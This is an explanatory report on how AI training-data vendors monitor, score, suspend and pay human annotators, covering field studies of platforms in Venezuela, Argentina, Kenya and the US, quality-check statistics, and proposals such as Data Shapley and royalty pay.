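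The people in these groups had reasons to exaggerate, and at least one was running a scam, so the investigation cannot show how many accounts are used by someone other than the account holder. But it gives vendors reason not to assume that the account holder did the work. If two people share an account, a worker-level score mixes their labels, and the account holder could be blamed for labels she never saw.

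An ID check at sign-up does not prevent account rental, because the real owner can pass it and then hand over the password. The vendor has to check again while someone is working. Suppose, for illustration, that a rented account's owner can take the required selfie in time for 80% of checks. One check would catch the rental 20% of the time, and ten checks would catch it 89% of the time. But if each check also wrongly rejected 1% of genuine workers, nearly 10% of them would fail at least once in ten checks. Any vendor that repeats its checks will catch more rented accounts but also reject more genuine workers, so it needs a quick way for a person to review failed checks before honest workers lose access.

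Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that, besides face checks, it uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect shared accounts, but did not explain what they are. A sudden change of device or typing rhythm could suggest that someone new is using an account. It could also mean that the worker has bought a laptop or injured her hand, so a vendor should ask her before suspending the account.

Vendors have a second reason to monitor workers, which is to detect answers written by AI. Clients pay for human expertise, and Dzieza reports that every data company forbids workers from using AI to write their answers. Screenshots can show a chatbot open in another tab but not one on a phone, so the software detects careless cheating more easily than determined cheating. It also records the screens of workers who follow the rule.

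Clients also want to keep their projects secret. Workers may see unreleased models, and their contracts forbid them from naming the client even to colleagues. Some are so afraid of breaking this rule that they invent code names for the projects' code names, such as "Poe" for "Raven". Recording screens may discourage leaks, but it creates more copies of the confidential material. Trackers on the same pages can reveal to outside companies which tasks a person is working on.

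### Which records link a label to a worker

| Record | What it can establish | Needed to trace a label to a worker? |
|---|---|---|
| Account code, task code and time submitted | Which account submitted the label, and when | Yes |
| ID document | Who opened the account | Only to get from the account to a named person |
| Face check during work | Whether the account holder was present at that moment | Only where account sharing is a real risk |
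| IP address and device | Whether someone used the account from a new place or machine | No, but it can reveal sharing |
| Pasted text and time taken | Whether the answer may have come from elsewhere | No, but it can help show who or what wrote the answer |
| Screen images | What else was on the screen | No, but they can reveal a chatbot |
| Keystrokes and cursor movements | How the person worked, moment by moment | No, though typing rhythm might reveal sharing |
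| Idle alerts | Whether the person had stopped typing | No |
| Advertising trackers | Which pages the person visited | No |

A vendor can confirm who is behind an account without keeping a long-term record of the person's face. After each check, it could store the result and the date and delete the facial measurements. If a question about a label came up a year later, the vendor could still show that the account holder had passed a check on the day the label was made.

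Whether a vendor should collect screen images and pasted text is harder to judge, because they can help it investigate machine-written answers. But a vendor could look for copied text by recording only what a worker pastes into the answer box, and not the rest of her screen. Limiting the recording matters most for people who work at home. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns in *Data protection and monitoring workers* that monitoring them is more likely to capture their family and private lives.

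Advertising trackers are the easiest records to give up because they don't show who made a label. They also send data to companies that have no part in the work, and workers may struggle to find out which ones. Northeastern University researchers found that only two of nine workplace monitoring platform companies publicly named the third parties that receive worker data.

A vendor could remove its advertising trackers, idle alerts and keystroke logs and still trace every label to an account. Workers would gain some privacy, but the client could still score each of them.

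## How workers are scored and cut off, and what field studies found

Vendors were scoring data workers long before anyone could trace a model's behavior to them. The vendors' software compares a worker's answers with some standard, combines the results into a quality score and uses that score to decide how much work she gets. A score based on how much each worker's data influenced a model would be added to this system. Studies of how the system already affects workers are therefore the best guide to the effects such a score might have.

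### From a checked label to a lost account

Miceli and Posada (2022) describe the process in detail in *The Data-Production Dispositif*. Between 2019 and 2021, they studied three platforms that operate in Venezuela and a labeling firm in Argentina. They did some of the tasks themselves, read 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients.

All three platforms scored workers in the same way. The software checked workers' self-consistency by repeating items, and treated a changed answer as spam. It mixed in gold questions, whose answers were fixed in advance, and counted any mismatch as an error. It also compared each worker's answer with those of other workers and took the most common one as correct. Miceli and Posada reconstructed this last check from interviews and earlier research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so it is less certain than the others.

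A careful worker can fail these checks if she changes her mind for a good reason, if the preset answer is wrong, or if the task has a bug. One Venezuelan worker said that bugs often led the platform to mark correct answers as mistakes, and that workers warned each other about such tasks on Facebook and WhatsApp.

Two of the platforms showed workers their accuracy at the top of the screen, and one also showed their earnings and the time they spent on each task. A worker with a low score could lose access to a task or to the whole platform. Every platform worker Miceli and Posada interviewed reported frequent bans from tasks. The researchers found these workers through online worker groups, where members swap advice on avoiding bans, so bans may be less common among other workers.

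Workers can also lose money they have already earned if they are banned. The platforms paid out only once a worker's balance reached a minimum of $5 to $12, and workers banned before then lost their balance. Workers earned about $20 in an average week, so the highest minimum was more than half a week's income. A worker called Juan found that he could not open his account. He never learned why, and he believed that asking in the platform's chat channel would lead to a ban. He opened a second account with the same email address, worked for a week, and lost that account too without being paid.

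At the Argentine firm that Miceli and Posada call Alamo, people do much of the checking. Reviewers and team leaders go over the labels, and a quality department measures output. A team leader said the measurements showed him where his team needed more support. The firm sometimes shares workers' scores with its clients.

### Software in place of a supervisor

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers. *Algorithmic Management*, an overview of the concept, traces the research on it to a 2015 study by Lee and colleagues. In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed later research, much of it about drivers, freelancers and office staff. They found that employers use software to direct, evaluate and discipline workers.

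Employers direct workers by recommending some actions and restricting others. On the platforms that Miceli and Posada studied, for example, annotators picked from a fixed list of labels and could not add labels or suggest changes. Employers evaluate workers by recording and rating what they do, then discipline them by rewarding those who comply and replacing those who do not. Ride-hailing platforms can immediately deactivate drivers whose ratings from passengers fall too low.

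Factories and offices controlled workers in these ways long before software did, with assembly lines that set the pace and rulebooks that set the procedure. Kellogg and colleagues argue that software records more of what people do, reacts immediately and is harder to understand. It is harder to understand, they say, because companies keep their methods secret, workers may lack the technical knowledge to follow them, and even specialists cannot always explain what a machine-learning system has learned. An influence score would probably be hard to understand for all three reasons.

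People who cannot understand an instruction may only pretend to follow it. Kellogg and colleagues describe salespeople at a telecommunications company whose software recommended which customers to approach. They could not see the reasons for its recommendations, which often contradicted their own judgment, so they followed them only for show. The company eventually fired many of the salespeople.

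Algorithmic management of data workers usually still involves people. *Engineered Precarities* (2026), a report by the Indian research group Aapti Institute and the German development agency GIZ, covers data workers and content moderators in Africa and Asia. It draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three group consultations. The report describes firms where people assign the tasks and others where workers report to team leaders and share team targets. This human contact can matter a great deal. In one firm, a worker under strain was able to ask a supervisor for a lighter load, which would not be possible if the worker dealt only with an automated task queue.

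### Learning to give the client's answer

Annotators who want to keep their scores up have to work out what the client considers correct. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) draws on 24 interviews that Miceli and other colleagues carried out, mostly at labeling firms in Argentina and Bulgaria. A reviewer in Argentina recalled being certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and then concluding that she had been wrong all along. When a potential client asked the same firm to devise its own categories for vehicles at a gas station, the team was uneasy about the freedom. A quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most.

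The Bulgarian team had to sort photographs of faces by sex, age and ethnicity, using seven ethnic labels that included "Latino" and "Korean". The annotator who ran the project called it easy and said nobody had asked him any questions about it. Yet nobody can reliably tell from a photograph whether a person is 64 or 66. Annotators may ask no questions because the instructions are clear, or because they have stopped expecting useful answers.

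In Venezuela, workers wrote guides for each other in Spanish because most of the instructions came in English. The guides translated the categories and explained how to avoid bans and keep accuracy scores high, partly by staying close to the majority's answers. One worker, Gonzalo, described a task on hateful posts in which the client would not have counted a call to "kick the latinos out" as hateful. Gonzalo, who is Latino, disagreed, but labeling it as hateful would have counted as a mistake. In another task, the instructions were not to mark an image as racist, although Miceli and Posada considered it clearly antisemitic.

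Clients have a reason to want this kind of obedience. An engineer at a German company defined noise as whatever does not fit the guidelines. When annotators label police cars for a self-driving car, they should all use the same label, and one who follows her own idea of a police car is making errors. But a preference label is supposed to record which answer the annotator prefers. If she picks the answer she thinks the client wants, the label records her guess about the client's opinion instead of her own preference.

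Scoring by agreement gives annotators a reason to hide minority views. Suppose that 30% of annotators consider a certain answer harmful, and that the platform grades each annotator against the majority of three colleagues. An annotator who thinks the answer is harmful can raise her chance of matching the majority from 22% to 78% by labeling it safe. Once everyone in the minority has learned this, all the labels will be "safe", and the client may well take that agreement as a sign of quality.

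### When one account is the whole income

A score's influence on a worker depends on what she would lose along with her account. In *Platform Extractivism*, a book based on research into three platforms in Venezuela, Posada (2026) argues that platforms have profited from the country's economic instability by targeting vulnerable people. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that he chose Venezuela after a colleague noticed heavy, unexplained web traffic from there to data work sites. The pandemic forced him to do all the fieldwork online.

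Venezuelans have at times made up nearly 75% of the workforce on some platforms, according to *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), which compares Venezuela with Argentina and Brazil. Many work through power cuts, on slow connections and old computers, so they can miss a time target without having done anything wrong.

Pay on the platforms was low but far above the Venezuelan minimum wage. Workers told Miceli and Posada in March 2021 that the minimum wage was worth about $1 a month, while they earned about $20 a week online. One worker, Olivia, had diabetes and paid for her own insulin. Going out to work during the pandemic would have put her life at risk. The platform was her only source of income, so she had little reason to challenge an instruction, even one that seemed odd.

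The competition for tasks also keeps people close to their screens. In *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) describes a mother in Caracas who logs in at 4 a.m. because the tasks may all be gone by 4:15. Her pay then depends on the reviews she gets. Mushro surveyed only 30 Latin American annotators and is affiliated with the vendor Sapien AI, so her survey is weak evidence of how common such days are.

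The Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers research their own workplaces, is one of the most useful sources of evidence from Kenya. Nineteen workers in Kenya, Venezuela, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany chose their own questions and published the results as reports, films, comics and other works. They know the job firsthand, and colleagues may tell them things they would not tell a visiting academic. The project does not measure how common each problem is.

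One of the Kenyan inquiries, by Mophat Okinyi, covers Remotasks, the Scale AI platform that shut down thousands of data workers' accounts in African countries in March 2024. Even an excellent score does not protect workers when a company withdraws from their country. A Brazilian inquiry describes how workers are promised work without a boss but face strict time and quality controls and rules they cannot see.

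The Aapti Institute and GIZ heard similar accounts in interviews and consultations. One expert described a limit of 50 seconds per task, and another described content moderators who could not skip anything in their queue. A consultation participant said that workers were not allowed a single mistake. These are individual accounts, several anonymous and some about content moderation, so they show what some firms do rather than what is normal.

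Not all data workers are as exposed as Olivia. A student with another job may find losing an account only annoying. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports on 137 interviews by a European research team led by ter Hoeven. About 8% of the workers the team classified depended entirely on data work as their main income, and they suffered most from poor conditions.

Harsh penalties can also damage the records on which tracing depends, because workers who fear losing their only income have good reason to keep a spare account. The Aapti Institute and GIZ cite a worker who lost several accounts and carried on using those of family members.

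### Time limits and suspensions in the United States

Americans who train AI models face much the same system. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union that includes Google contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, and 15 respondents were interviewed at length. Because the survey recruited people through social media and worker networks, workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

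Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made it completely clear what they had to achieve to remain in good standing. Another 50% found the metrics somewhat unclear, and 36% very unclear. One worker who had worked on several platforms asked how she could improve if she did not know why her work had been rejected.

Nearly a third of respondents (31%) had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker logged in to find a notice about a breach of community guidelines. The support team replied with what looked like a template. Three months later, a manager who knew the worker got the account restored. The worker concluded that an automated flag had been the only reason for the suspension.

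Accurate workers can miss a high accuracy target by chance. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said she and her colleagues had to be 97% accurate, although their instructions did not cover many of the AI answers they had to rate. A rater who is right 97% of the time has about a 35% chance of missing that target if the company checks 100 of her answers. If it checks only 20, one mistake is enough to fail her, and the chance rises to 46%.

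Sixty-nine percent of respondents had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker for the vendor Telus gave the example of checking whether a YouTube video broke the rules. The video might last three hours, but the target was five minutes, and anyone who took ten would be paid for five. At $14 an hour, a rate that other Telus workers reported, someone who took ten minutes would effectively earn $7 an hour.

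Many workers therefore avoid the tasks that need the most care. More than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time target was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. If the most careful raters leave hard items to people willing to rush, the careful raters' accuracy scores will rise while the labels on those items get worse. This is an inference from respondents' answers, since the survey did not examine any labels.

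Skipping a task is useful because it shows the client that the rater did not feel able to judge it. Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialized AI answers they lacked the expertise to assess. The survey report describes a policy change that encouraged them to rate the parts they understood instead. This gives the client more ratings, but a rating based on partial understanding looks the same in the data as an expert's.

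### Experts under the same rules

Hendrix reports that platform-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers. In the US survey, a former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked a response down. Managers discouraged an appeal and recommended producing more good work to raise the average. A worker with a PhD said that a project had recruited biology specialists and then given nearly all of them the same tasks as everyone else.

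Outlier's time limits could also leave experts unpaid. On some projects, a task expired after an hour and the worker lost all pay for it. On another, workers had two hours to make an AI model fail, and received nothing if it did not. The better the model was, the more likely they were to work for free. This rule rewards workers for finding quick, familiar failures, while the rare failures that a developer most needs to know about may take longer to find.

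The most recent evidence on experts comes from Dzieza's interviews with Mercor contractors, some of whom hid working time or used chatbots to meet falling targets. Like the US survey, the interviews are evidence of pressure on workers but don't show how it affected the data. Nobody has published a systematic study of how scoring changes the work of highly paid experts.

### Whether scoring makes the labels better

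Vendors have a reasonable case for scoring workers, because without it someone could click at random and earn the same pay as a careful colleague. Gold questions should work well on items with an obvious answer, where guessing is easy to detect and an honest worker is unlikely to fail.

Research on other kinds of work gives some reason to doubt that more monitoring improves work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues) combined many studies of electronic monitoring and found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with any increase in performance. Workers had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) lists higher productivity, better planning and greater safety among the possible benefits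 of workplace technology, and stress and lower job satisfaction among the possible harms of monitoring.

These findings do not fully apply to annotation. An employer can count what people produce in a warehouse or call center, but a preference label often has no correct answer to check it against. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which is closer to data work, describes software that monitors keystrokes, errors and productivity in real time, and links this monitoring to more stress and less autonomy. That workers are stressed or feel watched does not prove that their labels are bad.

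Clients' experience suggests that good communication improves data quality. Every machine-learning practitioner Miceli and Posada interviewed had bought labels from both platforms and firms like Alamo. They agreed that the platforms were cheaper but the firms' data was better, which they attributed to the firms' stable teams and the chance to talk to a project manager. Alamo also measures its workers heavily, so a lack of scoring does not explain the difference. The comparison rests on practitioners' impressions, and the firms' higher prices may explain part of the quality.

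The scores also focus attention on the worker, when the problem is often the instructions. The founder of the Bulgarian firm told Miceli and her colleagues that labeling errors came less from laziness than from misunderstood requirements. An American fact checker in the union's survey guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all unusable work. The manager and the worker gave the same explanation despite their different interests.

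Instructions can also teach workers to hide doubt. In one task, workers had to interpret search queries such as "apple", which might mean the computer brand, the fruit or a music company. The instructions told them to consider only the dominant meaning unless they had a compelling reason not to. On most of the platforms, workers could not send comments to the client. Clickrating, the exception, let workers comment on some tasks, and Miceli and Posada recommend that other platforms do the same.

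The evidence suggests that scoring deters careless work on easy items but encourages conformity on contested ones, and that time targets push people away from hard items. The relative size of these effects is unknown because none of the field studies compared the labels of closely scored workers with those of other workers. A vendor could test this by giving two randomly chosen groups the same items and pay, scoring only one group, and having experts judge both sets of labels without knowing which group produced them. The vendor should also compare how often the groups disagreed, skipped items or reported a problem, because a group that conformed perfectly would still score very well on accuracy.

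### What workers want from their scores

Few of the workers in these studies objected to having their work checked. They most often wanted an explanation. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, said the platform justified its silence about suspensions as a way to keep out scammers. She did not think this was a good enough reason to leave honest people guessing why they had lost their livelihood.

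Workers at Alamo wanted to know more about the clients and their products because they thought it would help them do better work. Alamo documented every change a client made to the instructions, which gave workers some protection because the firm could show that they had labeled the data as requested. Freelancers on platforms rarely have similar protection, although they may need it more.

Respondents to the US survey valued working from home and choosing their own hours, and many wanted to stay in the job if pay and conditions improved. For some, it was one of the few jobs they could do. About a third (34%) reported a disability, and others looked after children. Strict timers and idle alerts conflict with this flexibility, because a task can expire while a parent is seeing to a child.

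Workers also wanted proof of what they had done. Confidentiality agreements prevented one worker from giving details on her résumé, and several complained that they could see no way to advance. Alamo offered more opportunity to advance, although it paid only $1.70 an hour in 2019. One of its annotators, Nati, became a reviewer and then a quality analyst, and said that for the first time she had a desk and felt appreciated. The scores in these studies were mostly used to remove people, but a score that a worker could understand, correct and take to another employer would meet several of these wishes.

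### If influence scores joined the system

No study has tested how paid annotators behave when they know that their influence on a model will be measured, so what follows is inference. A vendor would most likely combine a worker-level influence score with other metrics and set a minimum, as it does now with accuracy. One clear advantage of the new score is that workers could not share the right answers in advance, as they can with gold questions, if the client had not yet chosen the validation set.

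An influence score is hard to cheat because it arrives only after the client has trained a model, but that delay also makes it hard for workers to learn from. The project may be over by then, whereas a gold question can reveal within minutes that a worker has misread the instructions. If she disputes a gold question, the vendor can show her the item and the expected answer, but for an influence score it can show her little more than a list of labels and an estimate of how each one affected answers she never saw.

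A label has more influence when it contradicts the reward model's current scores, so an annotator who fears being scored badly might also learn to pick whichever answer the model already favors. In the café example, that would cut her label's influence on the model's scores by more than half. She cannot see those scores, but she could ask a chatbot which answer is better and would probably often guess right.

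In that example, the model favored the critical answer, so caution would lead her to choose the better one. If the model already favored flattery, the same caution would lead her to approve of it. Only labels that contradict a model could correct it, and a worker who has to support a family and keep a minimum score would have the strongest reason not to submit them.

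## Paying workers by measured quality or contribution

A data worker's score can determine how much she earns as well as whether she keeps her account. Some vendors already pay only for work that passes their checks, and researchers have proposed paying people according to how much their data improves a model. Whether workers would gain depends on what they earn now and how accurately their contributions can be measured.

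### What data workers earn now

Pay varies widely, even for similar work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, covers 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the vendor Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst. Some of these gaps must come from grouping different jobs under one heading, since the law, medicine and finance group could include both a surgeon and a bookkeeper. At the top end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a rate of $400 an hour for attorneys.

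An advertised rate is a poor guide to income, because few workers can choose how many hours they get. In the 2025 US survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, data workers reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for that time. A worker with the median pay and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

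Training often goes unpaid too. AlgorithmWatch interviewed John, a British worker who started at Outlier on $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he actually earned about $11.25 an hour. Counting unpaid time, other Outlier workers estimated their hourly pay at about $4 in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These are individual estimates, but they are consistent with a 2022 study of workers in the Global South, cited by AlgorithmWatch, in which 34% of the time spent on a platform was unpaid.

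Other vendors pay by the task. According to Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025), Mindrift pays for each task completed accurately, at rates that depend on the local cost of living. The company posted more than 5,770 job advertisements in four months of 2025 but did not guarantee work to the people it accepted. Blessing, a Nigerian worker, spent nearly three months on assessments and waited another month for her first task. Mindrift later blocked her account for breaking a rule it would not name, and she never received the roughly $140 in it.

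Pay can also change without any change in the quality of the work. In late 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that the project paid $21 an hour and that Mercor offered the workers places on a very similar project at $16. Mercor attributed the lower rate to steadier work and higher limits on hours. According to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, a contractor who moved to the new project found the tasks nearly identical, while Mercor called the claims "inaccurate". If the contractor is right, hourly pay for nearly identical work fell by 24%.

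### Telling careful work from guessing

A client that wants to pay for careful labeling has to measure it first. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator who reads a share η (eta) of her items carefully and picks at random on the rest. The client cannot see η and can only estimate it by checking some of her labels.

The usual way to check an annotator's work is to have an expert label the same items and count how often the two agree. This works well when one answer is clearly better. If 95% of careful readers would choose answer A, a careful annotator will agree with a careful expert about 90% of the time, while an annotator who guesses will agree 50% of the time. But if only 60% of careful readers would choose A, the careful annotator will agree with the expert just 52% of the time, which makes her almost impossible to distinguish from the guesser.

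Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many items even an ideal test would have to check, given the exact probability that careful readers would choose each answer. On three of four preference datasets, the test needed 100 to 500 items per worker to reduce errors to a reasonable level. The fourth, in which most pairs had a clear winner, required far fewer. An annotator might label 1,000 items a week, so a client that had experts check several hundred of them every week might as well pay the experts to do the labeling.

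The researchers also consider it "nearly impossible" to judge one annotator reliably from the finished model's performance alone, because developers test the model on dozens of measures and train it on her labels mixed with other people's and with AI-generated data. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it gets some support from the errors in influence scores, which try to separate the effects of the mixed data.

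Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend self-consistency checks instead. The chance that a worker gives the same label twice is

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

Here δ (delta) measures a careful worker's inconsistency as the share of carefully read items on which her second answer is no better than a coin flip. Half of those second answers match her first by luck, so a fully careful worker contradicts herself on δ/2 of the repeated items. Someone who guesses throughout contradicts herself on half of them.

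This check needs no expert, and it doesn't penalize a worker for having unusual opinions, because it compares her only with herself. In the researchers' calculations, it usually gave more information per item than expert checks, especially where the answers were close. The formula assumes that careless workers choose at random. A worker who always picks the longer answer without reading either one would look perfect, because her choices would match every time.

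### What a bonus rewards

Suppose δ is 0.1, and a vendor gives each annotator 50 repeated items and pays a $100 bonus to anyone who repeats her own answer on at least 45 of them.

| Share of items labeled carefully | Average matches out of 50 | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47.5 | 96% |
| 95% | 46.4 | 85% |
| 90% | 45.3 | 66% |
| 80% | 43.0 | 28% |

A fully careful worker misses the bonus about 4% of the time by chance, while one who guesses on a fifth of her items still gets it 28% of the time. If the vendor repeated 200 items and kept the threshold at 90%, those figures would fall to about 0.1% and 6%.

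Whether she earns the bonus also depends on which items she gets. If her pairs are harder to separate, so that δ is 0.2, a fully careful worker will miss the bonus 38% of the time, slightly more often than a colleague with easier pairs who guesses on a tenth of them. A fair vendor would have to set a different threshold for each kind of task.

One drawback of adding checks is that workers can have less incentive to stay careful if the bar for the bonus stays the same. With 50 repeated items, a worker who goes from 100% to 95% careful lowers her chance of the bonus by 11 percentage points. With 200 items, she lowers it by only about 6, because she can be more confident of staying above the bar. A vendor can raise the bar, but then careful workers are again at risk of missing it.

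Liu, Wang and colleagues compared this kind of all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with the number of matches. They measured both against an ideal in which the client can see exactly how careful each worker is and pays for the level of care that is worth the money. Real schemes fall short of this ideal because a worker's pay depends partly on luck. Most people dislike that risk, so the client has to pay them more on average to accept it.

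Pay that rises with measured quality depends less on luck than an all-or-nothing bonus. In the example above, the vendor could replace the $100-or-nothing bonus with one that starts at $112 and falls by $6.24 for each mismatch. A fully careful worker would still average $96, and guessing on one item in a hundred would still lower her average by about $1.40. But her bonus would vary less by chance, with a standard deviation of about $10 instead of $19. The disadvantage is that this version punishes serious carelessness less, since a worker who guesses on a fifth of her items would average $68 instead of $28.

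With $n$ checks, the shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for rising pay, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for an all-or-nothing bonus, because workers adjust their effort to stay near the bonus threshold. Going from 50 checks to 200 would cut the shortfall to about a quarter of its size with rising pay and to slightly less than half with the bonus. These rates apply when the number of checks is large, so they are only a rough guide at 50.

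The conclusion assumes that workers can vary their care by small amounts and that they dislike risk. Earlier research found that the all-or-nothing bonus does best if workers can choose only between a few fixed levels of care. If workers cared only about average pay, rising pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks. Both assumptions seem reasonable for people who depend on this income, but nobody has tested the comparison by paying real annotators under the two schemes.

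### An experiment with 90 annotators

In a related paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) did use real workers, but to study which gold questions best reveal who is working carefully. They reasoned that a good gold question needs an answer nobody would dispute and must look like the rest of the work, so that workers can't concentrate on the test and rush everything else.

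Ninety people recruited through the research platform Prolific each compared nine pairs of answers and picked the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were gold questions, which have known correct answers, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base pay.

For 45 of the workers, the gold questions were two ordinary pairs of responses for which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain which response was better. The other 45 saw the same pairs with a line added to the prompt telling them which response to select. Survey researchers often use such instructions to check attention.

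| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if the worker passed | If the worker failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the two groups by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the instructions. That 4-point difference is less than a third of one question per worker, so it is only weak evidence that the ordinary-looking questions are better. The instructions may also have confused people. One told workers to select an answer that explained how to make a former partner feel bad on social media, although the task was to choose the safer response.

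Because the experiment offered everyone a bonus, it tested whether gold questions can detect careful workers, not whether a bonus makes workers more careful. The seven other pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would identify careful work on pairs that are hard to judge, where expert checks have the most trouble.

Using a reward model to choose gold questions could also lead a client to pay workers for agreeing with the model's mistakes. In tests on six datasets, the model's choice usually matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for the 10% of pairs on which it was most certain. The match was not perfect, and Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts review the selection.

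The same researchers point out that an all-or-nothing bonus has an advantage for the client, which can predict that workers will settle close to the threshold it sets. Pay that rises with quality gives the client less control over how careful workers are. A vendor that has promised its client a minimum standard may therefore prefer the all-or-nothing bonus, even though careful workers bear more risk under it.

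### Dividing the value of a model

Paying workers by contribution means paying them more when their labels improve the model, whereas paying for careful work rewards effort. The best-known formula for measuring contribution comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members, and in 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied it to training data under the name Data Shapley.

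The idea is to add the workers' data to the training set one worker at a time and record how much the model's value rises at each step. The order matters, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average:

$$\phi_w = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,v(B_w \cup \{w\}) - v(B_w)\,\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of workers, $B_w$ is the group that came before worker $w$ in a given order, and $v$ is the value of a model trained on a group's data.

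Suppose three annotators help train a model that reviews business plans. Ana and Ben both notice when a plan leaves out costs. Either one's labels are enough to teach the model this, which adds $60 to its value. Carla notices unrealistic sales forecasts, and her labels add $30. The model trained on all three sets of labels is worth $90.

| Order in which the data arrives | Ana adds | Ben adds | Carla adds |
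|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| Ana, Carla, Ben | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| Ben, Ana, Carla | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| Ben, Carla, Ana | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| Carla, Ana, Ben | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| Carla, Ben, Ana | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| **Average** | **$30** | **$30** | **$30** |

Each of them receives $30. The shares always add up to the full value of the model, and two people whose data is interchangeable always earn the same.

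Measuring each person's contribution by deleting their data and retraining the model would leave $60 unpaid. Without Ana's labels, the model still learns about missing costs from Ben's, and vice versa, so both sets of labels appear to be worth nothing. Only Carla would be paid, and she would get $30. Influence scores have a similar weakness.

Data Shapley's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Each possible group of workers would need its own trained model, and the number of groups grows from eight for three workers, counting the empty group, to more than a million for 20. Ghorbani and Zou reduced the work by randomly sampling the orders in which data is added, but even a few hundred training runs would be infeasible for a large language model. A client would therefore have to estimate the shares with methods that have some of the same errors as influence scores.

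### Royalties and data as labor

Data Shapley divides a sum of money but does not determine how large that sum should be. Under a royalty, the sum would depend on what the model earns. An annotator would keep receiving payments after the project ended for as long as the labels remained useful, as a songwriter does while people play the song. The hourly and per-task arrangements described above pay once. The blockchain companies OpenLedger and Vana have described schemes closer to a royalty, but for people who contribute their own data.

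A royalty that sounds generous could amount to little per person. If a developer set aside 1% of $10 billion in annual revenue for 100,000 data workers, they would receive an average of $1,000 each per year. That would add about 4% to the annual pay of the median worker in the US survey, or roughly what she earns in 67 hours.

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and two colleagues argued that technology companies treat the data people produce online as a free by-product, when producing it is a form of work that should be paid. A few very large companies buy most of the data, so individuals have little power to set a price. They thought competition, government action and unions of data workers could change this.

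Their proposal was mainly about internet users, who usually aren't paid for their data. Annotators already sell their labor, so they would benefit mostly from the part about unions. Some annotators in Kenya have begun to organize. Joan Kinyua, who has worked for more than 20 platforms, is president of the Data Labelers Association, which she and other workers founded in early 2025. She told the Pulitzer Center that a better system would include clear contracts, a way to raise grievances, and pay that matches "the value and difficulty of the work".

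A task's difficulty doesn't always match its value for training the model. A hard comparison that takes an hour may change the model very little, while an easy one may fill a gap in the data. An hourly wage pays workers for difficulty, which they can judge for themselves, but a royalty pays them for value, which they have to learn about from the client.

### Who bears the risk and who sets the measure

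If pay depends on results, workers share the risk that a model will fail. Suppose a worker earns a steady $400 a week, and her vendor switches her to contribution pay that comes to $200 in half of all weeks and $600 in the other half. Her average pay stays the same. But under one common way of modeling risk, in which doubling someone's income always improves their life by the same amount, the new pay is worth the same to her as a steady $346 a week. She loses the equivalent of $54 a week, although the client saves nothing. The client could have taken on this variation itself, because it largely cancels out across thousands of workers.

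In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, the client has to compensate workers for this risk because they would otherwise turn down the contract. That protects workers who have other options, but it would do less for people like the Venezuelan platform workers described earlier, who had few alternatives and would probably stay even if their pay became riskier without rising.

Contribution pay can also fall when a worker does nothing differently. When Ben joined the project, Ana's share fell from $60 to $30, although her labels were just as good as before. Clients often deliberately order several opinions on the same pair, and under Data Shapley that would lower workers' pay, even though the client asked for the overlap. A client might still say that the second set of labels really was worth less.

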